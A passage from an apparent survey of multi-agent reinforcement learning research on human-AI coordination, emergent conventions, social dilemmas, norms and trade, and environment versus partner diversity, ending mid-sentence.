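Success against human opponents is poor evidence that an agent will work well with human partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

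To test agents with human partners, Carroll's team built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. The game had five kitchens, each with its own coordination problem. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.

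The researchers compared three kinds of training partner: copies of the learner, a small evolving population, and a network that imitated people. The imitator learned from half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining two.

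Self-play agents adapted poorly to their human partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept moving in one direction until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in tests with a simulated human.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the learner may have benefited from seeing more varied situations rather than human behaviour in particular, since an imitator trained on so little data behaves erratically. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the evolving population had not helped. But that population had only three policies, and it replaced the worst with altered copies of the best, so it was a weak test of variety.

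### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got a different result with a much larger pool of partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, they used a two-stage training method called fictitious co-play.

1. Train 32 policies by self-play, each separately and from a different random seed. Save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained.
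2. Freeze all 96 versions, and train a new policy to play well with partners drawn at random from them.

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and versions saved at different points in training differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new policy has to adapt to them.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, with a human imitator, or in a population of 32 policies that all learned together. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though its lead over the imitator-trained agent was barely significant. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

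The varied skill levels mattered more than the varied conventions. When the researchers left out the untrained and half-trained versions of each partner, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Also varying the partners' network designs made no clear difference.

This result weakens the case that agents need human data to work with people, at least in small kitchens. However, the model of human play used for comparison was weak because it learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen. Fictitious co-play also took far more computation. Each partner trained for a billion steps, and the pool as a whole used 32 times as much experience as the final policy.

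### Hanabi and other-play

In the card game Hanabi, agents can avoid many arbitrary conventions without a pool of partners. Players work together to stack cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They see one another's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card, and the game ends when it has lost three.

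Self-play agents turn hints into private codes. In one pairing Hu and colleagues examined, a hint about one colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them without changing the game, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Each relabelling turns one code into another that works just as well.

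Other-play removes such codes by shuffling the labels during training. Self-play maximises *J*(π, π), where *J*(π, π′) is the expected score when policies π and π′ play together. Other-play maximises the average of *J*(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ. In practice, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling in every game, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. In the lever game, shuffling the nine identical levers reduces the expected score from each of them to 1/9, so the learner picks the 0.9 lever.

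Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. One addition to the base method was a side task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable.

| Method | Score with its copy | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
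| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play only with copies of themselves. With strangers, the worst method scores a tenth of what it scores with copies, while the best loses only two points. The side task alone helped more than other-play alone, possibly because it encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints about the cards.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45 and 85 percent of games, respectively. The study was small, but on the 20 decks that both agents played, the other-play agent scored higher on 15 and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.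 High cross-play scores between near-identical training runs are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will play with people.

Other-play needs someone to specify the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One of Hu's agents, for example, still used a hint about *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns symmetries from the game, including some that go beyond relabelling. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trains a ladder of policies all at once, each responding to the one below, and gets competitive results without being given any symmetries. Hu's team had earlier trained a similar ladder one level at a time and scored below 7 in cross-play.

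### Diplomacy

The same problem arises in Diplomacy, the seven-player game of temporary alliances. The players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and all move at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the version the researchers used, players cannot talk, so they must guess one another's plans from their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87 percent over 26 games. The results were very different when the researchers used the same method for the seven-player game. They tested one agent against six copies of another, so an agent as good as the rest would score one seventh, or 14.3 percent. SearchBot, an earlier agent,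 had learned from human games.

| One player | Six copies of | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Self-play started from human games | 2.2% |

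SearchBot does terribly among six DORAs, so DORA cannot simply be a weak player. Two runs of DORA that differ only in their random seed also do badly with each other. Each run seems to have reached its own equilibrium, in which an outsider that plays differently cannot find allies. The agent that started from human games does much better among human-like players but no better among DORAs.

A start from human games is not enough by itself, because an agent can drift away from human habits as self-play continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept human play as an anchor throughout training. Each simulated player maximised

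expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how much the player's choice of moves differs from that of a network trained to imitate people. The larger λ is, the more the player sticks to human habits rather than pursuing its score. Mixing players with different values of λ created a varied set of partners and opponents that all stayed fairly close to human play. The finished agent, Diplodocus, played with a small λ.

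Sixty-two people played 200 anonymous games, each with six humans and one agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, while DORA averaged 13 percent. An agent trained only to exploit the human imitator averaged 23 percent, but 50 games per agent are too few to tell whether Diplodocus is stronger.

The 2022 paper argues that self-play alone can fail in cooperative games even with unlimited computation. For example, agents that invent their own language have no reason to invent English. The same argument applies to a pool of self-play policies, which may contain thousands of conventions without including the ones people use. This problem is hard to see in Overcooked because a small kitchen allows only a few sensible ways to share the work.

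### Recent results

Since 2021, researchers have looked for better ways to fill a pool of partners than saving self-play runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists several, including rewarding partners for behaving differently from one another and giving each a random extra reward. Another method, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trains a model on recorded games and uses it to generate new partners. Training with these partners led to better play with real people than training with the original pools. But when the original pool had no strategies that used tomatoes, the policy trained with the generated partners didn't learn any either.

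In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different kinds of player, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then write a program for each to serve as a training partner. They tested the trained agents with hand-written partners that none had met in training. In Overcooked, agents trained with pools of self-play policies scored zero with their worst partner, whether or not the pool included past checkpoints. Agents trained with PopGen's partners averaged 31.2 with their worst partner, but the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6, so some runs probably did little better than zero.

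More variety among training partners does not always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared pools of partners in Overcooked and found that the most behaviourally diverse pool led to worse coordination with unfamiliar partners. Pools that helped the learner infer what its partner would do were more useful. Two partners can also take different routes through a kitchen while doing the same job, which many measures count as diversity but which gives a learner little to adapt to.

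Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the best recent results with people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained an agent with six partners, each saved at three stages of training, in many generated kitchens. In two kitchens it had not trained in, the agent scored higher with 73 human partners than five rival agents did, although four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens. Varying the layout alone did not remove the need for varied partners. In a simpler task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, an agent trained with only the layout varied scored about half as much with new partners in new layouts. The full method also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which accounts for some of its advantage.

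Arbitrary conventions can also cause problems for agents that never trained on the game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. The team would earn 10 by using the light with an agreed code, but it earns zero on average if Alice and Bob are equally likely to use the same code or opposite ones.

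Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the signal for a dog. Some much smaller models chose the safe option, and results for newer models were mixed. When every model received the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, they consistently took the safe 5 points. As with other-play, a shared rule for choosing a convention fixed the problem without any model having to practise with a pool of partners.

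### Protection or new kinds of cooperation

In fictitious co-play, a larger pool of partners helps only up to a point. Strouse and colleagues varied the number of separately trained partners, included past checkpoints of each, and measured deliveries with a simulated human. Deliveries rose from 8.4 a game with four partners to 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, reaching 10.8 with 128. Training with 32 partners but none of their past checkpoints led to only 4.7 deliveries a game, far fewer than training with four partners and their checkpoints. At least in these kitchens, useful differences among the partners mattered more than the number of partners.

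Agents trained with these pools mostly learned to fit in with others. Strouse's agents used both pots about equally, as people do, and kept moving when others got stuck. PopGen's agents filled the pot or served the soup depending on what their partner left undone. The agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained took the quickest option with a skilled partner, and with a beginner it made sure at least one pot was full. These skills are valuable, and self-play gives an agent little reason to learn them, but they help a team carry out a familiar task with a new member and are not new forms of cooperation like trade or lasting institutions.

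Training agents to adapt to different partners can even make them worse at teamwork. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in a harder version of the game, where players have to share information, fictitious co-play agents scored well below self-play agents even when each kind played with its own copies. The pool of training partners was small, and a larger one might have helped, but none of the methods solved the new kitchens.

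Training with frozen partners is unlikely to produce new kinds of cooperation, because the partners can't learn their half of a new arrangement. Partners that keep learning can, but they tend to become alike. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents. The members of each population learned together, and they scored about 23.5 with each other and about 20 with agents from the other population. Each population had developed its own code for colour hints, and the score between populations stayed high mainly because the agents seldom used those hints.

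## The case for many agents in one shared world

Researchers could put many learners, each with its own objectives, into one world and let them all keep learning, instead of giving one learner more partners to practise with. Leibo and colleagues argued for this in 2019, in the essay that defined the autocurriculum. They called the essay a manifesto, and its argument is based more on biology and economics than on experiments with learning agents.

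### The problem problem

Leibo's team define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many complex environments, so an agent can become only as clever as its environments require. People have to design those environments, and good ones are scarce. They call this the "problem problem".

Other learners can supply new problems. Someone playing alone on a Go board could try to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, after which there is nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go. The board is no bigger, but each player now has to deal with whatever the other has learned.

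Learners need this kind of push because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs sometimes. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the chance of stumbling on a particular unrewarded sequence of actions falls exponentially with its length. An agent choosing at random among eight actions would hit on one specific ten-step sequence about once in a billion tries. The usual remedy is to make agents sometimes try actions they currently rate as worse. Leibo and colleagues instead propose "exploration by exploitation", in which each agent always does what seems to bring the most reward. It still explores, because the most rewarding behaviour keeps changing as the other agents learn.

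### Rivals outside the group and conflict inside it

In the essay, a "challenge" is any change that makes a different policy optimal. An exogenous challenge comes from outside, as when a rival changes its strategy and the old reply stops working. Ordinary self-play produces challenges of this kind. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict among a group's members. For example, cells in a body, insects in a colony and people in a society can all gain at the expense of the whole.

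A single rival can stop providing new challenges, since two players may reach an equilibrium or fall into the cycles described earlier. The 2019 essay makes an exception for huge games such as Go and chess, where self-play kept producing new ideas. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, rediscovered several standard sequences known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations.

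Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, are more pessimistic about two-player games. They argue that the range of useful strategies shrinks as players improve, so the players' experience stops being new, and that innovations that build on one another seem possible only outside two-player zero-sum games. Their evidence is the spinning-top study by Czarnecki and colleagues, which found few strategies at the highest skill levels of the games it sampled. But this finding does not show how long players take to reach those levels, and in Go that might take longer than anyone will ever train.

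Conflict inside a group may be a longer-lasting source of problems. On a shared pasture, each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone shares the damage, so the herders overgraze. An institution, which in the essay means a system of rules, norms or beliefs, can prevent this by having the group punish offenders. But punishing takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to the others. The group can hire watchmen, but then someone has to monitor them.

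Leibo's team conjecture that social dilemmas have a "no-free-lunch" property, meaning that solving one always creates another. They haven't proved this, and they list formalising it among their open questions. In some published models the later dilemmas disappear, for instance because spotting offenders takes little effort. They reply that monitoring real fisheries and forests often takes a lot of effort. The designers of a simulated world decide how much effort monitoring takes, so they could easily build one in which solving the first dilemma doesn't create another.

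### Two ratchets

A society gains little from new problems if it keeps forgetting how it solved the old ones. Other animals also have rivals and conflicts within their groups, yet they have not accumulated technology as people have. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula alone will produce enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not". They think humans differ because they have an exceptionally long cultural memory, and they describe two feedback loops through which innovations could accumulate.

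The first is the cumulative-culture loop:

1. A growing population competes harder for the same resources.
2. The pressure leads some people to discover better techniques.
3. Other people copy these techniques accurately.
4. The techniques help more people survive, so the population grows again.

A larger population creates the pressure and also helps preserve skills. A skill that only one artisan knows can die with that artisan. If each expert has an independent 50 percent chance of dying without a successor, a skill known by ten experts has about a one in a thousand chance of being lost, compared with one in two for a skill known by a single expert.

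The second loop is self-domestication. In a larger group, people have more chances to break norms and live off others' work. Small-scale societies have often executed aggressive members, which over many generations makes aggression rarer. People then tolerate strangers better and communicate more, which may have helped language develop. Language makes gossip more accurate and punishment easier to coordinate, so the group can sustain more institutions.

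Neither loop is evidence about neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The memory argument is especially weak for them because a laboratory can store every past version of a network and bring any of them back as an opponent. AlphaStar's league did this with hundreds of players, though each match had only two. Training also doesn't select against aggression unless the designers add that selection. And, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge, agents that learn by imitation can only pick up behaviour that somebody already shows.

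Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, but this evidence is hard to interpret. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) note in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* that several mechanisms could explain such a correlation. Larger groups might create more competition, forget less, or bring together more ideas from distant places.

### What needs more than two parties

Some social phenomena require at least three agents, though not a large population, whether or not the analogy with evolution holds. A coalition in a zero-sum game needs two allies and an opponent. Reputation needs a third party who learns how one agent treated another, and third-party punishment needs a bystander who acts on that knowledge. Two agents can barter, but competition between sellers needs two sellers and a buyer, and a merchant needs someone to buy from and someone to sell to.

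Two agents can ruin a shared resource, but larger groups are more likely to. Suppose that taking one more apple earns the taker 1 point but loses the group 3 points in regrowth, split evenly among the agents. A lone agent would lose all 3 points, so it should leave the apple. With two agents, the taker loses 1.5 points and should still leave it. With four, the taker loses only 0.75 points, so every agent does better by taking the apple, whatever the others do.

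Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of a third player in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and fixed one player's policy. In 54 percent of the games, some fixed policy left the other two in a social dilemma, where they would gain by cooperating but fear or greed gave them a reason not to.

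They then trained agents on a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and, on each turn, either gives one away or discards it. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins 1 point, shared equally in a draw. Two players who swapped chips would earn half a point each and leave the third with nothing. Independent learners never found this alliance and instead learned to discard everything, which gave each a third of a point. When a program that copied one learner's moves replaced another player, that learner soon began to give chips away.

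The researchers next let players propose contracts, each naming a partner and an action for both sides. If two proposals matched, the game forced both players to comply. Two agents with this ability reliably formed an alliance against a third without it. In a later version, agents could break a contract but lost a point for doing so, and they still learned to sign gifting contracts and mostly honour them. Training had to push them to make offers, because early on they found that signing usually led to a penalty. The problem arose with only three players, and the researchers supplied the means of enforcing promises that solved it.

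### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Leibo, Perolat and their co-authors turned the idea of population pressure into an algorithm. They named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to population growth. A *species* is a set of individuals that share one network, and an *island* is a separate copy of the game. Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm stores, for each species, a probability for every island, and uses it to assign each individual to an island at random.
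2. Every island plays one episode.
3. The experience of all individuals in a species, wherever they were, trains that species' network.
4. The algorithm averages each species' returns on each island and raises the probability of the islands where it did well.
5. An additional term spreads the probabilities out, so that a few individuals still go to less successful islands.

An individual's probability of being assigned to an island is *e*^*w* divided by the sum of *e*^*w* over all islands, where *w* is an island's weight. With two islands of equal weight, 960 individuals split about evenly. If high returns raise one island's weight by 1, its probability rises to 73 percent, and about 702 individuals go there in the next episode. A successful strategy therefore has to keep working as the island fills up. The total population is fixed, which limits the computation needed. The paper acknowledges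 that this makes the method a model of migration, since one island can grow only if others shrink.

The first test was a game called Clamity. Agents start as swimming larvae near the centre of a 36-by-60 grid. At any moment a larva can settle and become a clam, which can't move for the rest of the 250-step episode but grows a shell and filters food from the water. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps away, out of sight. For a lone larva that hasn't found them, settling one step earlier always means one more step of feeding, so it learns to settle immediately and never discovers the patches.

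Crowding removes this trap. Clams whose shells touch get no food, so agents do better by swimming a little further than by settling in a packed centre. If there are enough agents, some spread out far enough to reach the patches. To check whether individuals had learned something, the researchers tested each trained network alone on an otherwise empty map.

| How the agent trained | What it did when tested alone |
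|---|---|
| Alone, on 32 copies of the map | Settled for the poor starting area |
| Alone, with a curiosity reward | Found the patches now and then, mostly early in training |
| In a fixed group of 32 | Found the patches, but less consistently, and eventually forgot them |
| In groups whose size changed with success | Found the patches and kept returning to them |

This is good evidence that competitors can teach an agent something it would not learn alone, even with a standard form of artificial curiosity. The results from the fixed group show that much of the benefit came from having neighbours, and changing the group sizes apparently made it more reliable. The changing groups also helped the researchers choose the size of the fixed group. They chose 32 because the most successful islands had settled at about that size, and someone who started with a fixed group would have had to guess.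 The game also suits the method, because crowding makes the option that traps a lone learner less rewarding. Extra agents would not push each other away from that option in a game where it stayed as rewarding however many agents chose it.

A second game, Allelopathy, tested division of labour. Two types of shrub grow in a field and suppress each other's growth. The reward for each shrub rises as an agent eats more of the same type in a row, and drops back to the lowest level when the agent switches. An agent that eats only one type therefore benefits from neighbours that clear away the other.

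The researchers compared one species of 960 individuals with four species of 240 each. The four species earned more, both in total and per individual. Both versions settled at the same number of agents per island, so the advantage came from the larger policy population rather than from more agents. A single network has to learn both diets and how to decide which individual follows which, while separate networks can each learn one diet.

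### Harvesting a commons

The best-known learned examples of social structure come from games about shared resources. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), 12 agents with separate networks collect apples for 1,000 steps. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples are nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two are nearby, and no chance if none are. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, but they earn no reward for a hit.

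A single agent, on a smaller map, learned to harvest without destroying its supply. The group of 12 went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, the agents were too clumsy to do much damage, and apples stayed plentiful.
- They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
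- From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot one another. With some agents always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

The recovery happened because the agents reduced the number of harvesters, not because they learned restraint. They also shot more often than was good for the group. In a version where only some agents could shoot, shooters always earned more than non-shooters by late in training, although the group would have collected the most with seven non-shooters.

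Something like property also appeared in these experiments, though it depended heavily on the shape of the map. When only one of the 12 agents had a beam, that agent defended a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. With more entrances, or no walls, that advantage disappeared.

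### Punishment and norms

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used groups of five agents. In their Harvest game, as in Perolat's, agents can take too many apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. An agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

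The researchers then changed what some agents wanted. If *r*ᵢ is an agent's own reward and *N* is the number of players, its new reward is

*r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × (total by which others are ahead of it) − β/(*N* − 1) × (total by which it is ahead of others)

The α term resembles envy and the β term resembles guilt. In Harvest, a single envious agent among the five was enough to stop overharvesting, because it fined agents that took too much. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained. In Cleanup, guilt worked better. In groups made up entirely of guilty agents, two of the five ended up regularly cleaning the river, but guilty agents were easy to exploit if too few others were also guilty.

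The 2019 manifesto cites this policing as an institution that emerged from learning. The agents learned when and whom to punish, but the designers had given them the envy that made punishment worthwhile and the ability to fine others.

A later study, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), tried to get norms to emerge from punishment. Every agent could see all acts of punishment. Each agent trained a second network to predict what the group would disapprove of, and earned a bonus for punishing in line with that prediction. In one game, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the new design agreed on a single colour more often and earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished.

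The agents sometimes settled on blue, which none of them preferred, because a slight early habit of planting blue and punishing those who didn't had grown into a norm. The norms also needed artificial help to last. Vinitsky's team froze the prediction networks after 50 million steps, and in a second game where the networks kept learning, cooperation rose and then decayed. One explanation they offer is that once nobody breaks a rule, the network gets no more examples of violations and forgets the rule. Freezing the networks served the role that cultural memory has in the manifesto.

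Arbitrary rules can help agents learn useful ones. In Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, agents forage for berries, some of which are poisonous with a delayed effect. Being punished for eating the poisonous berries gives agents an immediate reason to stop. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped agents learn to enforce and obey rules faster and more stably, probably because it gave them more practice.

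*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) similarly tested reputation, combining it with third-party punishment and a choice of partners. Cooperation was highest when an agent's reputation reflected both how it had played and whom it had punished. Reputation based only on punishments was not effective enough to make cooperation widespread.

### Trade

Johanson's bartering experiments come closest to a market. They used 16 separately trained agents, ten of which played in each episode. Half the players were good at growing apples but preferred to eat bananas, and the other half were good at growing bananas but preferred apples. An agent could offer, for example, two apples for one banana, and the game completed the exchange if a nearby agent had made a compatible offer. At first the agents slowly grew the fruit they wanted to eat, but later they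 specialised in the fruit they were good at growing and traded it for the other.

When the researchers made a fruit scarcer or more desirable, production and prices mostly moved as introductory economics predicts. In maps where different fruits were plentiful in different regions, prices also came to differ by region. Some agents became merchants without being assigned the role, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. This became profitable only after other agents had learned to trade and prices had diverged, a good example of one innovation creating the opportunity for another.

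Ten agents were enough for trade to develop, but the designers had given them a way to trade and had chosen their skills and tastes so that trade would benefit both sides. The study also found that changes to the rewards, the trading actions or the agents' networks could prevent trade.

### Large groups and small ones

Far larger simulations exist, including Neural MMO and the predator–prey world of *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). But having many agents does not guarantee cooperation, as Weng and Lee (2026) show in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents, all using the same network, on a grid where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent observed only its own last move and its neighbours' last moves, so the network had 32 possible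 inputs.

Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more during training, especially when the reward for cheating was high. Splitting the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, made cooperation more robust without changing the number of agents. Giving the network a measure of training progress as input also made it more robust. Cooperation also held up better on the grid, where neighbours formed local clusters, than when the links between agents were random.

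| Experiment | Players in one episode | Separately trained policies | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | 3 | 3 | Enforceable contracts |
| Cleanup and Harvest | 5 | 5 | Fines, and envy or guilt |
| Fruit market | 10 | 16 | Skills, tastes and a system of offers |
| Apple commons | 12 | 12 | A beam that removes rivals |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 900 | 1 or 10 | Fixed neighbours |

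Alliances, policing, trade and territory all appeared with at most a dozen players. These experiments support moving beyond two-player zero-sum games, but they give little reason to think that hundreds of agents are necessary. A supporter of large populations could fairly answer that the ratchets are supposed to matter over much longer periods, and that none of these worlds lets agents build on what earlier generations left behind. The central prediction therefore remains untested in these experiments. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation" and that each mechanism alone had brought only partial success. They expect a combination of mechanisms to do better.

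Johanson and colleagues doubt that the presence of other agents would ever be enough on its own to drive innovation. They imagine putting 100 of the best available agents into a realistic 3D world, where the agents can talk using a language model and fully understand the words for everything around them. They don't expect this to start a runaway growth of culture, as it should if innovation were purely social. Such a world might give the agents no reason to invent anything, and an empty room would give them nothing to invent with.

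## The case that the environment sets the limit

Tic-tac-toe between perfect players always ends in a draw. Once two agents have learned to play it perfectly, neither longer training nor more varied opponents will teach them a better way to play. Some researchers think that most simulated worlds have the same problem, though less obviously. On this view, other agents push a learner to discover the strategies its world allows but cannot make new ones possible.

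Suarez and colleagues, who built Neural MMO, stated the view most plainly in 2019 when they wrote that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". They compared simulated worlds to climates. Organisms compete everywhere, but jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountain peaks. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't isolate the environment's effect, because a jungle also holds far more competing organisms than a desert.

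This seems to conflict with the claim that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment, as in Go. The two claims are compatible if a "rich" environment is one that rewards many different ways of acting, even if its rules are few. Go is rich in this sense, unlike tic-tac-toe. But nobody can tell in advance from the rules how rich an environment is. Suarez's team modelled their world on online games because people were already known to play those games in complex ways. They accepted that this might look like cherry-picking, but replied that the whole point was to design a world that produces complex play.

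Experiments have mostly tested a narrower claim, which is that agents learn more general skills if their surroundings vary during training.

### More levels or more policies

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, varied both the environment and the set of policies. They used four games played on grids:

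- In *HarvestPatch*, six players collect apples, and a patch that they strip bare never grows back.
- In *Traffic Navigation*, eight players gain a point for each destination they reach and lose a point for each collision.
- *Overcooked* is a two-player kitchen game like the one described earlier, with tomatoes instead of onions.
- *Capture the Flag* is a simplified two-against-two version of the shooting game.

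A program generated each game's levels, such as new kitchens or new arrangements of walls. In the first experiment, the researchers trained a single policy with copies of itself on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. They tested it, again with its own copies, on 100 levels not used in training. They repeated this ten times for each game except Capture the Flag, for which they report nine runs.

| Game | New levels, after training on 1 | New levels, after training on 10,000 | Training levels, after training on 1 | Training levels, after training on 10,000 |
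|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 96.9 | 112.5 | 152.4 | 114.6 |
| Traffic Navigation | 6.3 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 59.0 |
| Overcooked | 0.4 | 274.0 | 359.7 | 284.4 |
| Capture the Flag | 3.0 | 150.5 | 213.6 | 161.7 |

Training on more levels improved agents' performance on new levels in all four games. The effect was largest in Overcooked, where a single soup is worth 20 points. Agents trained in one kitchen scored 0.4 points in new kitchens. Training in ten kitchens raised the score only to 2.8, but 100 kitchens raised it to 103 and 1,000 to 245. The improvement in HarvestPatch was only 16 percent, perhaps because collecting apples takes similar movements on any map.

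This generality came with somewhat lower scores on the levels the agents had trained on. Some of the drop may be chance, since scores after training on one level depended heavily on which level it was. But Capture the Flag shows a similar drop when every policy plays on the same map, one they had all trained on. Ratings there peaked at 1,245 for policies trained on 100 levels and fell to 1,124 for those trained on 10,000. On new maps, ratings kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000.

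When HarvestPatch games mixed agents from different training runs, the highest scores went to agents trained on a single level who played with five agents trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents trained on the most levels who played with five trained on the fewest. Broad training may have taught agents to leave more apples on the trees, which greedier agents could then take. If so, training can make an agent better for its group but lower its own score when it plays with unfamiliar agents.

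In the second experiment, McKee's team used a single training level and varied the number of separately trained policies from one to eight, or up to 16 in Capture the Flag. They picked the players for each episode at random from this population. They then tested players from different populations together on the same level. The table gives ratings for Capture the Flag and average rewards for the other games.

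| Game | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | 16 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 191.6 | 190.5 | 186.7 | 184.2 | – |
| Traffic Navigation | 56.8 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 58.8 | – |
| Overcooked | 199.5 | 263.6 | 281.1 | 302.9 | – |
| Capture the Flag | 751 | 936 | 1,042 | 1,123 | 1,145 |

The number of policies made no significant difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. In Overcooked, a population of eight scored about 50 percent more than a single policy. In Capture the Flag, the gap between one policy and 16 corresponds to the larger population winning about 91 percent of matches. Most of the benefit in Overcooked and Capture the Flag came from the first few extra policies.

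### Measuring how differently policies behave

A population of eight might contain eight policies that all behave alike. To check for this, McKee and colleagues devised a measure called expected action variation, which works in any game with a fixed list of actions:

1. Play some episodes with each population, and save a random sample of the situations that come up.
2. Give each policy each situation many times, and record how often it chooses each action.
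3. For each pair of policies in a population, compare these frequencies in every situation.
4. Average the differences over all situations and all pairs.

If two policies choose action *a* with probabilities *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*), the difference between them in that situation is

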